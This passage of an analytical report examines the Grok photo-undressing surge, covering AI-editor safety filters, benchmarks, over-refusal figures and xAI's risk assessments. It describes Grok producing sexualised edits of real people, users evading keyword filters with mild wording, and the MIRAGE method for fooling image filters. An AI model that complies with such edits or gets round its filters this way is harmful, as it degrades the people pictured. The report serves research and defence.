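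A newer version of the rules, headed SpaceXSI *Acceptable Use Policy*, addresses edited photographs of real people much more directly. It keeps the old clause and adds a ban on undressing real persons, or otherwise altering their image to show them in an "intimate or sexual context". The new wording probably dates from after the surge, since researchers who consulted xAI's policy in June 2026 still listed the January 2025 version. The ban covers the act of altering an image as well as the resulting picture. It makes no exception for people who agree to the edit, so, read literally, it forbids a woman to make a revealing edit of her own photograph.

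OpenAI took another approach in the October 2025 version of its *Usage policies*, which prohibits certain uses of a person's likeness "without their consent", including photorealistic images. Lack of consent is central to the wrong, but consent is also the hardest condition for software to check. The senators focused their questions on the gap between the two approaches, asking whether each company's definitions covered suggestive pictures without nudity, including altered clothing, body-shape edits and "virtual undressing".

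### What software can tell from a photograph

A photograph doesn't show whether the person in it consented to an edit. A woman may have agreed to the photograph's publication and still object to what a stranger wants to do with it. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that people who post an innocuous picture would not reasonably expect an AI tool to sexualise it, and noted that someone other than the person pictured may have posted it. A user can easily claim that the woman agreed to the edit, whether or not she did.

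When someone replies to a post and asks @Grok to edit the picture, X can tell whether the request comes from the account that posted it. X could have let only the poster request edits of people, or at least revealing ones. Bouchaud found that nearly all replies mentioning @Grok came from someone other than the original poster, which suggests that such a rule could have covered most requests. The poster isn't always the person in the picture, but the rule would have stopped strangers from using @Grok to edit Julie Yukari's photograph as they did, unless they first saved it and uploaded it themselves.

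Software can identify people by matching their faces against a set of known faces, which works for celebrities because their pictures are everywhere. To recognise private people, a company would need a database of their faces. OpenAI's policy forbids customers to use its services for such databases without the consent of the people in them. This is a sensible restriction, since a tool for identifying any stranger from a snapshot would create opportunities for stalking. An image editor can block requests to undress someone in a photograph without identifying that person.

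It helps to know whether the person in a picture is real. A classifier may not be able to tell, but a company can mark the pictures its own tools generate and check uploads for that mark. It could then treat every unmarked picture as showing a real person. This would sometimes restrict edits of an invented character whose picture came from another company's generator or had its mark removed, but that is a small loss compared with treating a real person as invented.

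Age estimates are least reliable around the eighteenth birthday, where accuracy matters most legally. Make-up, lighting and the edit itself can all make someone look older, so the original photograph is a better basis for the estimate than the edited one. A company that allows revealing edits of adults has to get this estimate right every time, whereas one that refuses them for everyone would still refuse the edit if it mistook a girl of 17 for a woman of 19.

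### Asking the person first

The least demanding consent check is a declaration. OpenAI lets users upload pictures of other people to make videos with Sora 2 only after they attest that those people have agreed, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. This takes an honest user one click. It may make a careless user think, and it gives the company a clear reason to close the account of someone who lied, but it won't stop a person who intends to humiliate an ex-partner.

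A stronger check would compare the face in the photograph with a short live video that the user records of their own face. This could work well for people who want revealing edits of themselves. But the company would then hold biometric data, which can leak, and would have to defend the check against recordings and fakes. The method also fails for group photographs and for photographs of relatives who have died. If the company required the check only for revealing edits, people who wanted to repair a grandmother's wedding picture would not have to take it.

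The Privacy Commissioner of Canada has previously held that websites hosting pornographic pictures should have rigorous measures to ensure that everyone depicted has consented. The Commissioner accepts that verifying consent may be impractical on a general social network or a free chatbot, but does not accept that this reduces the companies' duty, and holds that if they can't verify consent, they have to prevent the pictures. This seems right, because the difficulty comes from the companies' decision to let anyone edit photographs of anyone, and the people in the photographs had no part in that decision.

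Opt-outs make people responsible for protecting themselves. In 2025 ChatGPT let people opt out of having their likeness generated, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) remarked that politicians seemed either to have decided against it or not to know about it. If people with press offices don't opt out, the dental nurse is unlikely to. To enforce her choice in an image editor, the company would need a reference picture of her face and would have to compare every upload against it. She would then have to opt out and provide a picture again at every other company.

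A simpler option, which needs no face recognition, is for a network to offer a setting that stops its own editor from working on the pictures a person posts. Digital Camera World reported that some artists announced they would stop sharing their work on X after it introduced the "Edit Image" button. Such a setting would have met much of their objection with little inconvenience to anyone else. It would protect far more people if it were on by default, because most users never change default settings. It still would not cover pictures of a woman that her friends post, or copies that someone saves and edits elsewhere.

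### Photographs that editors refuse

Another approach puts the protection into the photograph itself, so every copy carries it. Earlier methods add faint noise that disrupts the editing model, but computing that noise requires access to the model's inner workings, which companies keep secret. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) targets the input image filter instead. It alters a harmless photograph so that it looks much the same to people but the filter misclassifies it as sexually explicit. The editor then rejects the upload, whatever the instruction.

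They could not inspect the companies' filters either, so they used eight openly available models as stand-ins. Most of these convert a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. The researchers chose five images and three short texts with sexually explicit content as targets. A program then adjusted the photograph over 5,000 small steps to bring its embedding closer to the targets in all the models at once. In symbols, it looks for the change δ to a photograph x that makes this sum as large as possible:

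φ₁(x + δ) + φ₂(x + δ) + … + φ₈(x + δ), with no value in δ larger than 16/255

Each φ is the average similarity between the altered photograph and the targets, as computed by one model. The limit prevents any colour value of any pixel from changing by more than 16 steps on a scale of 255, or about 6%. A change that works on eight models has a fair chance of working on a ninth that the researchers have never seen.

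The stand-in models shrink a picture to a few hundred pixels across, so for large photographs the program also scored random patches at full resolution. With half the permitted change, this raised Grok's refusals from 17% to 75%.

Nasery and colleagues tested 148 pictures, including 48 of people, through the programming interfaces of three commercial editors in June 2026. They used ordinary instructions, such as placing a person in an office, so that any refusal would be due to the altered picture. The best earlier method succeeded on at most about 14% of the pictures with any editor. The table gives the share of MIRAGE pictures that each editor refused, including after attempts to remove the protection.

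| Condition | GPT-Image (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Grok (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-strength change, all 148 pictures | 100.0% | 88.5% | 94.0% |
| Half-strength change, pictures of people | 89.6% | 75.0% | 77.1% |
| Cropped square and sharpened, as on social media | 73.0% | 77.0% | 75.0% |
| Cleaned first with an open AI editor | 56.2% | 64.6% | 78.0% |
| Protection reversed with similar open models | 8.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

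The protection survived compression, blurring and screenshots, which pictures go through as they circulate online. Someone with technical skill can remove most of it, although the attempt sometimes damages the picture so badly that the edit no longer resembles the person. The method does not work against an open editor run on someone's own computer, because there is no filter to fool.

Results like these would still be valuable against the casual abuse that filled X in December, because most of those users typed a short public request and would not have bothered to remove a photograph's protection first. But the researchers tested xAI's programming interface, and @Grok may handle pictures differently. They also saw success rates against Grok fluctuate considerably between early and mid-June, and they suspect silent updates were the cause. A person who protects a photograph today can't be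 sure the protection will still work next month.

The burden of protecting pictures falls on the potential victims. Protecting one picture takes about 15 minutes on a professional graphics processor, so an album of 200 would take about 50 hours. Pictures that are already online stay unprotected. The stronger change can leave visible flaws, and it also blocks the owner's harmless edits. A side effect that may be worse is that a social network that scans uploads with a similar classifier could mistake a protected family photograph for pornography. If the picture shows a child, the mistake could be serious for the parent who posted it.

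MIRAGE would also stop working if developers made the filter harder to fool, which they have reason to do. Developers could protect everyone at once, without adding noise to anyone's photographs, by refusing the abusive edits directly.

### What a ban on revealing edits would cost

The most direct remedy is to refuse revealing edits of any real person, even if that person consents. The system then doesn't need to identify anyone or verify consent. For explicit requests to @Grok, Fontana and colleagues' figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that a ban would have blocked about 26 edits of other people for each edit that users said was of themselves.

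There are still good reasons to hesitate. Satirists have long drawn powerful people in undignified states, and a picture of a president in swimming trunks can make a political point. Artists work from photographs of models who have agreed to pose nude. A surgeon may want to show a patient how her chest could look after reconstruction, and someone who has lost weight may want to see how a swimsuit would look on them before buying it. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini was tasteless at worst. xAI and X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that people use their tools for "personal" and "artistic" purposes.

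Other tools can serve most of these uses. A clinic can use specialist software under medical privacy rules, and an artist with a willing model can run an open editor. Satire is harder to move to other tools because its value depends on reaching a wide public, but it concerns people in power. A developer could permit mild ridicule of public figures and still refuse to undress them, though it would have to decide who counts as public. None of these arguments requires a general-purpose chatbot to edit photographs of private individuals to show them in their underwear.

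A ban also needs careful wording. A rule against pictures that show more than a certain amount of skin would stop someone from changing the colour of the swimsuit in their own holiday photograph. A rule that compares the original picture with the edited one and blocks edits that leave a person wearing much less would allow the new colour but block the change from sari to bikini. It would also block some innocent requests, such as replacing a winter coat with a summer dress, unless the developer set a sensible threshold. It would miss edits that change the pose but not the clothes, so the developer would also need a separate check for sexual content.

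Fashion businesses have already run into filters that block too much. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone in the lingerie trade wrote that Google's image model had cut the cost of photo shoots but then suddenly started blocking ordinary product pictures. Users in another thread on the forum, *Nano Banana Pro*, complained that swimwear advertising had become impossible and that the filters had flagged even a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. For shops that edit photographs of real fashion models, a developer could offer verified business accounts and require signed releases from the people pictured.

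The service also rejected the lingerie seller's text-only requests when they contained common words for swimwear and nightclothes. These refusals did little to protect anyone's likeness, because a text-only request for a lingerie model normally produces an invented woman. A developer could relax these restrictions for adults and still refuse to undress a woman in an uploaded photograph.

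## What safety filters read in an editing request

To block a request to undress a woman in an uploaded photograph, an AI editor's safeguards must first detect it. Suppose a man uploads a colleague's office portrait and asks the editor to replace her suit with swimwear. The portrait is harmless, a clothes shop could send the same instruction about its own model, and the result looks like an ordinary swimwear picture. Filters that check the photograph, the instruction and the result separately can all work as designed and still let the edit through.

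The output filter's strictness depends on its rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test of image filters that must follow different policies, includes a general social media policy that allows swimwear but blocks provocative poses. *SafeVision* (2025) presents a filter with a stricter category for "highly sexy content", which includes thin swimsuits such as micro bikinis. Neither set of rules can distinguish the colleague's edited portrait from a swimwear model's photograph that looks the same.

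### Keywords and innocent wording

xAI's explanation for the surge was that users had chosen innocuous words. It told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it already had filters on both input and output, and the example in the Commissioner's findings is classifiers that check for particular words, such as "child". A check of this kind relies on users to describe what they are uploading. If someone uploads a photograph of a girl and doesn't mention her age, the check has nothing to match.

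A filter that relies on a word list will miss words that aren't on it, whether users chose them to evade the filter or because they were the natural words to use. xAI's account therefore describes its filter's limits as much as its users' cunning. AI Forensics found that simple requests were enough, and argues that xAI could have foreseen the misuse.

Keyword filters can still be useful. CIR concluded that X could have blocked the recurring phrases in the 1,625 abusive requests it collected on 7 January without much effect on other users. This is probably optimistic, because CIR used keywords to find the requests, so its collection favours those a keyword filter would catch. Two days later, CIR's analysts needed only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were already using to make CSAM. Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026), from a company that sells AI-detection software, reported on 6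 January that X seemed to be limiting certain prompts and that users were continuing with indirect wording.

A longer list of words would also catch more harmless requests, because many requests for abusive edits use the vocabulary of ordinary fashion and photography. Fontana and colleagues had an AI model sort their 1,526 confirmed cases by the kind of change requested. By its count, users asked for more revealing clothing in 60.4% of cases and for clothes to come off or more of the body to show in 42.2%. But they asked for a new pose or camera angle in 20.2%, a different fabric or more transparency in 14.7%, and a change in the cut of a garment in 9.9%. These shares overlap because three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. In 28.4%, users asked for a particular costume, typically by attaching a second picture that showed it, so the instruction didn't have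 to describe the clothes at all.

xAI later told the Commissioner that it had improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing. It had also started developing and testing a filter that considers the context of a prompt. The Commissioner published this in June 2026, more than a year after @Grok began editing photographs.

### Judging a picture and a text together

A filter that receives both the picture and the instruction can still fail to combine them. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 8,187 pairs of real pictures and short texts. In one pair, a photograph of a rooftop accompanies a remark about wondering what falling feels like. People rated each picture and text alone, then each pair, as safe, borderline or unsafe. The researchers asked 17 AI models to classify the pairs.

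The models were typically more than 90% accurate when the danger was obvious in the picture or the text. Accuracy fell to between 20% and 55% when the picture and text were each safe but unsafe together. In 34% of the errors on these pairs, the model had classified both the picture and the text correctly but misjudged the combination. Instructions to work through the picture, the text and the combination in turn helped the weaker models but made almost no difference to the stronger ones.

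Telling a model to be more or less cautious didn't solve the problem either. With one set of instructions, Google's Gemini 1.5 refused 90.8% of unsafe requests but also 62.4% of borderline ones that it should have answered. With another, it refused only 10.4% of the borderline requests, but only 53.9% of the unsafe ones.

Requests with a second picture, such as a costume to copy, pose a similar problem. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested combinations of pictures that are each harmless alone. Commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent caught between 10% and 30% of the harmful combinations. Three general-purpose models did much better, with GPT-5.4 catching 59%, Claude Opus 4.6 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 71%. Gemini also wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe combinations, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's moderation service. Newer models have since replaced all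 three and may score higher. The results suggest that a developer who relies on an ordinary moderation service will miss most harm of this type.

### EditSafetyBench

Those two studies tested content classifiers, not image editors. Yang and colleagues tested editors directly with EditSafetyBench, published in November 2026. They varied the picture and the instruction separately to find out whether an editor's decision depends on one or both.

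The researchers took 660 images from an existing collection, 60 in each of 11 risk categories, including violence, hate, self-harm, politics and sexual content. Half the images in each category were safe and half were unsafe. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers scored candidate images with OpenAI's moderation model, then chose the safe images with the lowest scores and the unsafe images with the highest.

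They paired every image with the same nine instructions, which made 5,940 pairs. Three instructions were neutral (such as adjusting the brightness), three reduced risk (such as blurring sensitive details), and three were openly unsafe (such as adding unsafe elements). Since the wording was the same for every image, any consistent difference between safe and unsafe images had to come from the pictures.

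The team ran all the pairs through four systems: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini, Alibaba's hosted Qwen editor, and the open version of Qwen, which the team ran on its own machines. The open version returned a picture every time. The table gives the allow rates for the other three.

| Image | Instruction | Gemini | GPT | Hosted Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 89.4% | 93.2% | 98.5% |
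| Safe | Risk-reducing | 88.8% | 92.8% | 98.5% |
| Safe | Openly unsafe | 13.1% | 18.5% | 97.9% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 75.8% | 77.6% | 88.0% |
| Unsafe | Risk-reducing | 79.8% | 79.5% | 89.0% |
| Unsafe | Openly unsafe | 12.7% | 18.3% | 87.7% |

Yang and colleagues summarized these results with three measures, each a share of requests that the system blocked. They counted persistent technical errors as blocks because Alibaba's service seemed to block requests by returning errors.

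| Measure | Requests it covers | Better score | Gemini | GPT | Hosted Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe over-refusal | Neutral edits to safe images, and all risk-reducing edits | Low | 14.0% | 11.5% | 4.7% |
| Unsafe intent refusal | All openly unsafe instructions | High | 87.1% | 81.6% | 7.2% |
| Unsafe neutral refusal | Neutral edits to unsafe images | High | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% |

Gemini blocked 10.6% of neutral edits to safe images, 11.2% of risk-reducing edits to safe images and 20.2% of risk-reducing edits to unsafe images. Its over-refusal score of 14.0% is the average of these three rates.

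Whether Gemini and GPT allowed an edit depended mainly on the wording of the instruction. When the instruction was openly unsafe, replacing a safe image with one of the worst in the collection changed the share of requests allowed by less than half a percentage point. When the instruction was neutral, the same replacement lowered that share by about 14 percentage points for Gemini and 16 for GPT, so the image had some influence. The third measure is the most debatable, because brightening a violent photograph may do no new harm, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the right response depends on the service.

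GPT was inconsistent even in how it responded to the text of a request. It blocked every request that used one of the unsafe instructions but allowed 33% of those that used another, although OpenAI's moderation model had given both instructions the same score. The researchers suspect that a single word in the first instruction triggered the refusals.

Yang and colleagues also repeated the test with 200 everyday images unrelated to the risk categories. Over-refusal fell to 3.6% for Gemini and 0.7% for GPT, but GPT also blocked fewer openly unsafe instructions (68.5%, down from 81.6%). The lower blocking rate is more worrying for abuse of ordinary people's photographs, because almost a third of the unsafe instructions got through when the picture gave no cause for suspicion.

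Sexual images were the exception. Across all nine instructions, Gemini allowed 65.2% of edits to safe images in this category and 24.4% of edits to unsafe ones. GPT allowed 60.4% and 14.8%. Even Alibaba's hosted service, which blocked little else, stopped 61.9% of edits to unsafe sexual images. In the hate category, GPT allowed slightly more edits to unsafe images than to safe ones.

Yang and colleagues attribute this exception to classifiers for nudity and sexual content, which companies have used for more than a decade. Hateful and political content depends more on context and is harder to recognise from a picture alone. The results support the researchers' conclusion that filters can take account of the uploaded picture, but the classifiers responded to pictures that were already sexual when uploaded. The colleague's office portrait would count as a safe image, so this protection would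 not apply.

### What the results can say about Grok

Yang and colleagues did not test Grok, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how many abusive requests it would have refused. They also tested older or smaller models than the best available in late 2026. The OpenAI model they tested was a "mini" version of a 2025 model, and the company has since changed its safeguards. OpenAI's April *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 lists checks on text and images but no combined analysis of the two. The September card for the next version adds a combined analysis aimed specifically at malicious edits.

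The researchers recorded only whether a system returned a picture, not whether the picture was harmful. Each of their nine instructions had to make sense for every image, from a protest to a hospital ward, so none asked the system to change a particular person's clothes. The researchers also left out deliberate attacks, which others study separately and which can use the uploaded picture as well as the written instruction.

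In the benchmark, two large companies' editors relied much more on words than on pictures. An editor like that will be weakest when the words are mild, which fits both xAI's account of innocuous terms and AI Forensics' finding that simple requests worked. But this doesn't prove that Grok failed for the same reason.

The first row of the allow-rate table covers ordinary images with harmless-looking instructions, and the benchmark counts any refusal there as over-refusal. This is correct for Yang and colleagues' own neutral instructions, since brightening or cropping a safe photograph is harmless. But the request to put the colleague in swimwear would fall in the same row if someone labelled her portrait and the wording separately. An editor could produce that picture and still get a perfect score on all three measures. If its developer taught it to refuse such requests, its over-refusal score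 would get worse.

Labeling the photograph and instruction together would solve this, as in Palaskar and colleagues' data, where people could mark a combination as unsafe even if each part was safe. For an image editor, the label must also account for the resulting picture, because a vague instruction can produce either a harmless picture or an abusive one.

### Comparing the result with the original

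A filter that compares the edited picture with the original can measure more than how much clothing has gone. Imagine a classifier that scores how sexual a picture is, from 0 to 1. The developer could block an edit when the same person appears in both pictures and

score of edited picture − score of original > 0.3

In a hypothetical example, an edit might raise the score of the colleague's portrait from 0.05 to 0.55. The filter would block it because the score rose by 0.50. An edit that changes only the colour of a swimsuit in a holiday photograph might leave the score unchanged at 0.55, so the filter would allow it.

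The comparison works regardless of the user's wording or language, and whether or not a second picture supplied the costume. With a good enough classifier, it could also catch many of the changes in pose, fabric and body shape that Fontana and colleagues found. The filter should compare each result with the first photograph in the conversation, because some users asked @Grok for a follow-up when the first result wasn't sexual enough. If it compared each result only with the previous one, three edits that each raised the score by 0.2 would pass one at a time and add up to 0.6.

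Some abuse would still get through. If the original photograph is already revealing, the score has little room to rise. Edits can also humiliate people without sexualising them. CIR classed 34% of the requests aimed at men as not explicitly sexual, and many of these asked for degrading changes. AI Forensics gives the example of removing a Muslim woman's hijab, which a score for sexual content would probably miss.

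There is some evidence that image checks catch violations that prompt checks miss. In OpenAI's tests for the April card, its image model produced 685 pictures that broke the rules. The prompt checks would have caught 77.2% of them, the image check 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%. In a mode where the model reasons about the request first, the prompt checks would have caught only 47.8% and the image check 76.9%. These tests covered every kind of prohibited content, and OpenAI did not report edits separately.

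Fontana and colleagues' study comes closest to a trial of the comparing filter. Their AI model, an open one from Alibaba, received the conversation along with the original and edited pictures where available. It judged whether the user had asked for an intimate picture of a real person and, by comparing the pictures, whether Grok had complied. Of its 2,643 flags, 1,117 were false alarms. If the model missed no abuse, its false-alarm rate among the 50,041 conversations, leaving out the 1,526 confirmed cases, was

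1,117 ÷ (50,041 − 1,526) ≈ 2.3%

During the surge, @Grok posted about 1.6 million images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate did not class as sexualised. At the same rate, the filter would have wrongly blocked about 37,000 of them. That seems a small loss beside three million sexualised images, although the mix of requests was different in those weeks. It would be harder to justify on a service with little abuse.

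How much abuse the model missed is less certain. In a check of 200 conversations, it found more than 98% of both the requests for intimate pictures and the cases in which Grok complied. But half of that sample came from flagged conversations, which made up only 5% of the total. If one in a hundred of the unflagged conversations was abusive, the model missed about 470 cases and caught about 76% of the abuse. The people who checked its work also sometimes disagreed about whether an edit had made a picture more intimate, so some errors will remain however good the model is.

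An output filter also takes time, and it can't start until the picture is finished. In Yang and colleagues' test, requests took an average of 6.1 seconds with Gemini and 17.6 seconds with GPT. The researchers paid between one and four cents per image for the hosted services. If an output filter rejects a picture, the company has already spent money making it, which a prompt filter can avoid by refusing the request first.

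The added delay depends on the type of filter. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, compared a model that gives its verdict in one step with one that writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning model took about 150 times as long. If the one-step check took a tenth of a second, the reasoning check would take 15 seconds, roughly as long as the edit itself. Na found that the one-step model was slightly better overall at judging chatbots' replies, but the reasoning model was better at recognising harmful images, with an F1 score of 70.9% against 65.5% on one test set. Neither model had to compare an edited picture with its original, so their accuracy at that task is unknown.

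A developer could run a quick comparison on every edit that shows a person and send only the uncertain cases to a slower model, so most users would hardly notice the delay. A public account such as @Grok could allow even more time for checks, because people who tag it in a thread are not usually waiting for the result.

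## What X and xAI assessed before release

Testing its filters before release could have shown xAI how often they let revealing edits through. The fullest account of what xAI and X Corp. did instead comes from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, who obtained written answers from both companies. Much of it concerns privacy impact assessments (PIAs), which are written studies of how a new service could affect people's privacy and how the company will limit those effects. A PIA is a forecast that staff can write without asking the model for a picture, so a company can have a complete PIA and no test results, or the reverse.

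### What the privacy assessments covered

X Corp. wrote one privacy impact assessment (PIA), for Aurora, the image model that xAI introduced in December 2024. It extended this PIA to Grok Imagine only in March 2026, eight months after Grok Imagine replaced Aurora and about two months after the surge. xAI wrote a PIA for Grok in general. The table compares these assessments with the releases.

| Change | X Corp. | xAI |
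|---|---|---|
| Aurora, December 2024 | PIA | General PIA for Grok |
| Images and editing through @Grok, spring 2025 | Nothing beyond the Aurora PIA | No separate PIA, because xAI saw no need |
| Grok Imagine, July 2025 | Added to the PIA in March 2026 | No separate PIA mentioned |
| "Edit Image" button, December 2025 | No PIA before release | No separate PIA mentioned |

X Corp. also claimed that it did a security assessment when it built Grok into X. The Commissioner gives no details, so it isn't clear whether the assessment covered misuse by ordinary users or only the security of the system.

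xAI argued that @Grok needed no PIA of its own because the account involved no new processing of data. It called @Grok "an alternative means of access" to two existing services, making a picture and posting it on X. The Commissioner agreed about the data but still thought @Grok needed its own PIA, because everyone who can open the thread sees the picture, whereas Standalone Grok shows it to one user. The disagreement is really about what a PIA should measure. A company that asks which data it collects will find almost no difference between the two routes. If it asks what happens to the woman in the photograph, it will find a large one.

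### Why xAI rated the risk as low

xAI did think of sexual abuse. In its PIA it named photorealistic images made for sexual exploitation or blackmail as a possible malicious use. Yet it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its existing safeguards. The Commissioner cites no test of how well those safeguards worked on photographs of real people, and without one the rating was only as good as the company's confidence in its filters.

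Besides the filters, xAI relied on a cap on requests from people who weren't logged in. It reasoned that the cap would hinder anonymous abusers and push others to log in, so that it could trace their activity to an account and close it. This is a sensible defence against a few people who know they are doing wrong and want to do a lot of it. A blackmailer who needs hundreds of pictures would run into the cap and wouldn't want the pictures tied to an account.

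The cap could do little about @Grok, because people have to be logged in to X to tag an account. Users also made their requests in public under their own account names, so knowing that xAI could trace them evidently didn't deter them. They could see others doing the same and keeping their accounts.

Limits on individual users also fail when many people each make a few images. If a service allowed each user 20 images a day, a hundred persistent abusers could make at most 22,000 over eleven days. Half a million people making six each in that time would produce three million without anyone reaching the limit. These figures are hypothetical, but thousands of different users requested the images in AI Forensics' sample. Closing accounts is also a poor defence, since staff would have to deal with thousands of people who had already posted their pictures.

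The Commissioner also criticised xAI for not considering that many users might generate sexualised deepfakes if the safeguards were inadequate. xAI still pursues abusers one at a time. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man who, it alleges, used Grok to make CSAM and explicit deepfakes of minors and adults, according to the OECD AI incident monitor's entry *xAI Sues User for Creating Child Sexual Abuse Deepfakes with Grok AI* (2026). Suing a serious offender is reasonable, but like closing an account, it happens only after the images have been made.

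### How later changes raised the risk

The harm that an editor does depends roughly on three things:

harm ≈ number of attempts × share that succeed × harm from each picture

Grok Imagine preserved faces better than Aurora, which made victims easier to recognise and each picture more harmful. X Corp.'s privacy impact assessment at the time covered only Aurora.

Automatic posting also raised the harm from each picture, since colleagues, strangers and the victim herself could all see it. It raised the number of attempts too, because each published edit could inspire more. Suppose each one leads on average to r further edits, and each of those does the same. While r is below 1, the total is

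total edits = original edits ÷ (1 − r)

A hundred original edits grow to a total of 200 if r is 0.5 and 1,000 if r is 0.9. If r exceeds 1, the total keeps rising until people lose interest or the company steps in. In a private app, r is close to zero because nobody else sees the result. A company could therefore run a model in an app for months without trouble, but see a trend grow out of control within days if it ran the same model with the same filters on a public account. This is why it was a mistake to treat @Grok as just another way to access the model.

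The "Edit Image" button made edits easier, which raised the number of attempts, but its results stayed private by default, so it probably had less effect on r.

Together, these three changes could have greatly increased the harm even if none looked alarming by itself. If each had tripled the harm, the three combined would have multiplied it by 27. A developer that checks only whether the latest change is small can miss the combined effect, so each assessment needs to cover the whole product as people will use it.

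The Commissioner concluded that the companies had released image generation and editing "without having properly assessed the risks", and that with forethought they could have built a less invasive tool at comparable cost. The findings include no cost estimates. The claim about cost is plausible for simple measures, such as keeping @Grok's edits of people private, but less certain for a filter that checks every picture.

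### What xAI's published tests measured

A PIA is only one kind of evidence. xAI also publishes documents about its safety tests, but the risk frameworks it issued in August and December 2025 and its model cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 contain no results for image generation or editing.

xAI's risk frameworks set out which dangers the company intends to measure. In February 2025, a month before @Grok could make pictures, the *Draft Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025) discussed malicious use mainly in terms of weapons of mass destruction and large-scale violence. The August version (xAI, 2025) focused on events that could cause more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it set numerical conditions for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of honesty. None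 of the conditions covered sexual images. The omission is not surprising, because frameworks of this kind exist mainly to prevent catastrophes, but it means an image editor could meet every published condition and still undress people on request.

The August framework also presented Grok's public use on X as an example of "evaluating use in real-world environments", with staff watching and responding quickly. xAI (2025) kept this passage in a new version dated 30 December, two days after X Corp. started its crisis protocol and nine days before the companies restricted @Grok. Monitoring public use is a valuable addition to testing, but it is an unacceptable substitute when the product edits real people's photographs, because every failure staff discover this way may already have harmed someone. The December version also mentions "red-teaming and internal testing", but only as a general way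 to spot critical incidents, without connecting them to image tools.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that the company claimed to have evaluated the model internally but gave no details. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. In the main test of misuse, xAI gave the model thousands of written requests for help with serious crimes, and a second model judged whether Grok 4 had refused. Grok 4 answered at most 1% of the requests, even when xAI added text intended to defeat its safeguards. xAI also described an input filter for CSAM requests and concluded that the model presented a "low risk" of malicious use overall.

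xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, six weeks before the surge. The new model answered 5% or 7% of the harmful requests, depending on whether it reasoned before replying. xAI disclosed that its earlier results, supposedly for six languages, had covered only the English requests. It also measured how often its input filter missed dangerous questions. The filter missed 3% of those about restricted biology, and 20% when the user tried to manipulate it with added instructions. xAI named CSAM among the filter's targets but published no error rate for it.

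These tests could show little about @Grok, because each consisted of a single written request that openly broke the rules. Grok could have refused them all and still sent the image model a mildly worded request to change a stranger's clothes.

xAI's later documents are only partly different. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published three months after the surge, reused the refusal test from the Grok 4 card. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has a separate section on child safety. In a framework that took effect in June 2026, xAI (2026) listed new integrations that "materially increase risk" as a possible reason for a fresh evaluation. Such a rule could have prompted a review when xAI connected its editor to @Grok. But the framework's four main areas of risk are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so staff who follow it may still not consider sexual images of real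 people.

Although xAI has published no image tests, it may have tested Grok Imagine separately and kept the results private. Its model cards mainly cover language models, and the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes one that accepts images only to interpret them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* shows that publishing image tests is feasible. PetaPixel's *xAI's Grok AI Lets Users Create 'Spicy' NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported that employees and selected influencers had access to Grok Imagine before the public did. Influencers can show whether a tool is fun to use, but those invited to promote it are unlikely to test whether it can be used to humiliate strangers.

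### Who did the safety work

There is some evidence that xAI had few people to run such tests. Two or three people handled safety for most of 2025, according to Washington Post sources cited in The Biggish's *xAI's 2-3 person safety team enabled Grok's deepfake crisis, governments respond*. This is a second-hand summary, and the count may not include everyone who worked on filters or moderation. In July 2025, days before Grok Imagine launched in the app, an xAI employee wrote that the company "urgently" needed engineers and researchers for its safety team, in a post quoted in Berger Montague's class-action complaint, *Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026). The post is consistent with a small team, though large teams also advertise urgent vacancies.

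Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Kim v. X.AI Corp* (2026) is a complaint about the dismissal of Devin Kim, an engineer at xAI from April 2024 to September 2025. Kim says that in December 2024, after the release of Grok's image model, he told co-founder Jimmy Ba and safety adviser Dan Hendrycks that safety work had too few resources. He alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless" and later fired him for raising concerns. He also alleges that most of the safety team then left, which would place their departures in the months around the surge.

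These are allegations by Kim, who is seeking damages. His complaint mostly concerns racial and political bias and the danger that Grok could help people make weapons. It doesn't allege that nobody tested the image tools. Kim also says Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba failed to carry out his instructions. According to Kim, Musk complained in September 2025 that Ba could not name a single rubric, or set of scoring rules, that xAI used to evaluate its models.

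Kim describes building two internal platforms that employees used to evaluate models, and says thousands of workers also used one of them to collect training data. xAI therefore seems to have had the equipment and staff to test an image editor on a few thousand photographs. A shortage of safety specialists could explain why nobody designed such a test, but it doesn't show that the company was unable to run one.

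### What the class actions allege

Berger Montague, a law firm representing a woman whose photograph Grok edited to show her in a revealing bikini, alleges that xAI "did not use appropriate red teaming" and that the deepfakes would never have existed if it had. The firm claims that filtering training data, filtering prompts or checking finished images would each have prevented them too. That is too confident, since each of these safeguards misses some abuse. The firm also alleges that xAI either had no classifier for finished images or used one ineffectively. This wording suggests that the lawyers didn't know which was true, and their allegation about red teaming may also be a guess.

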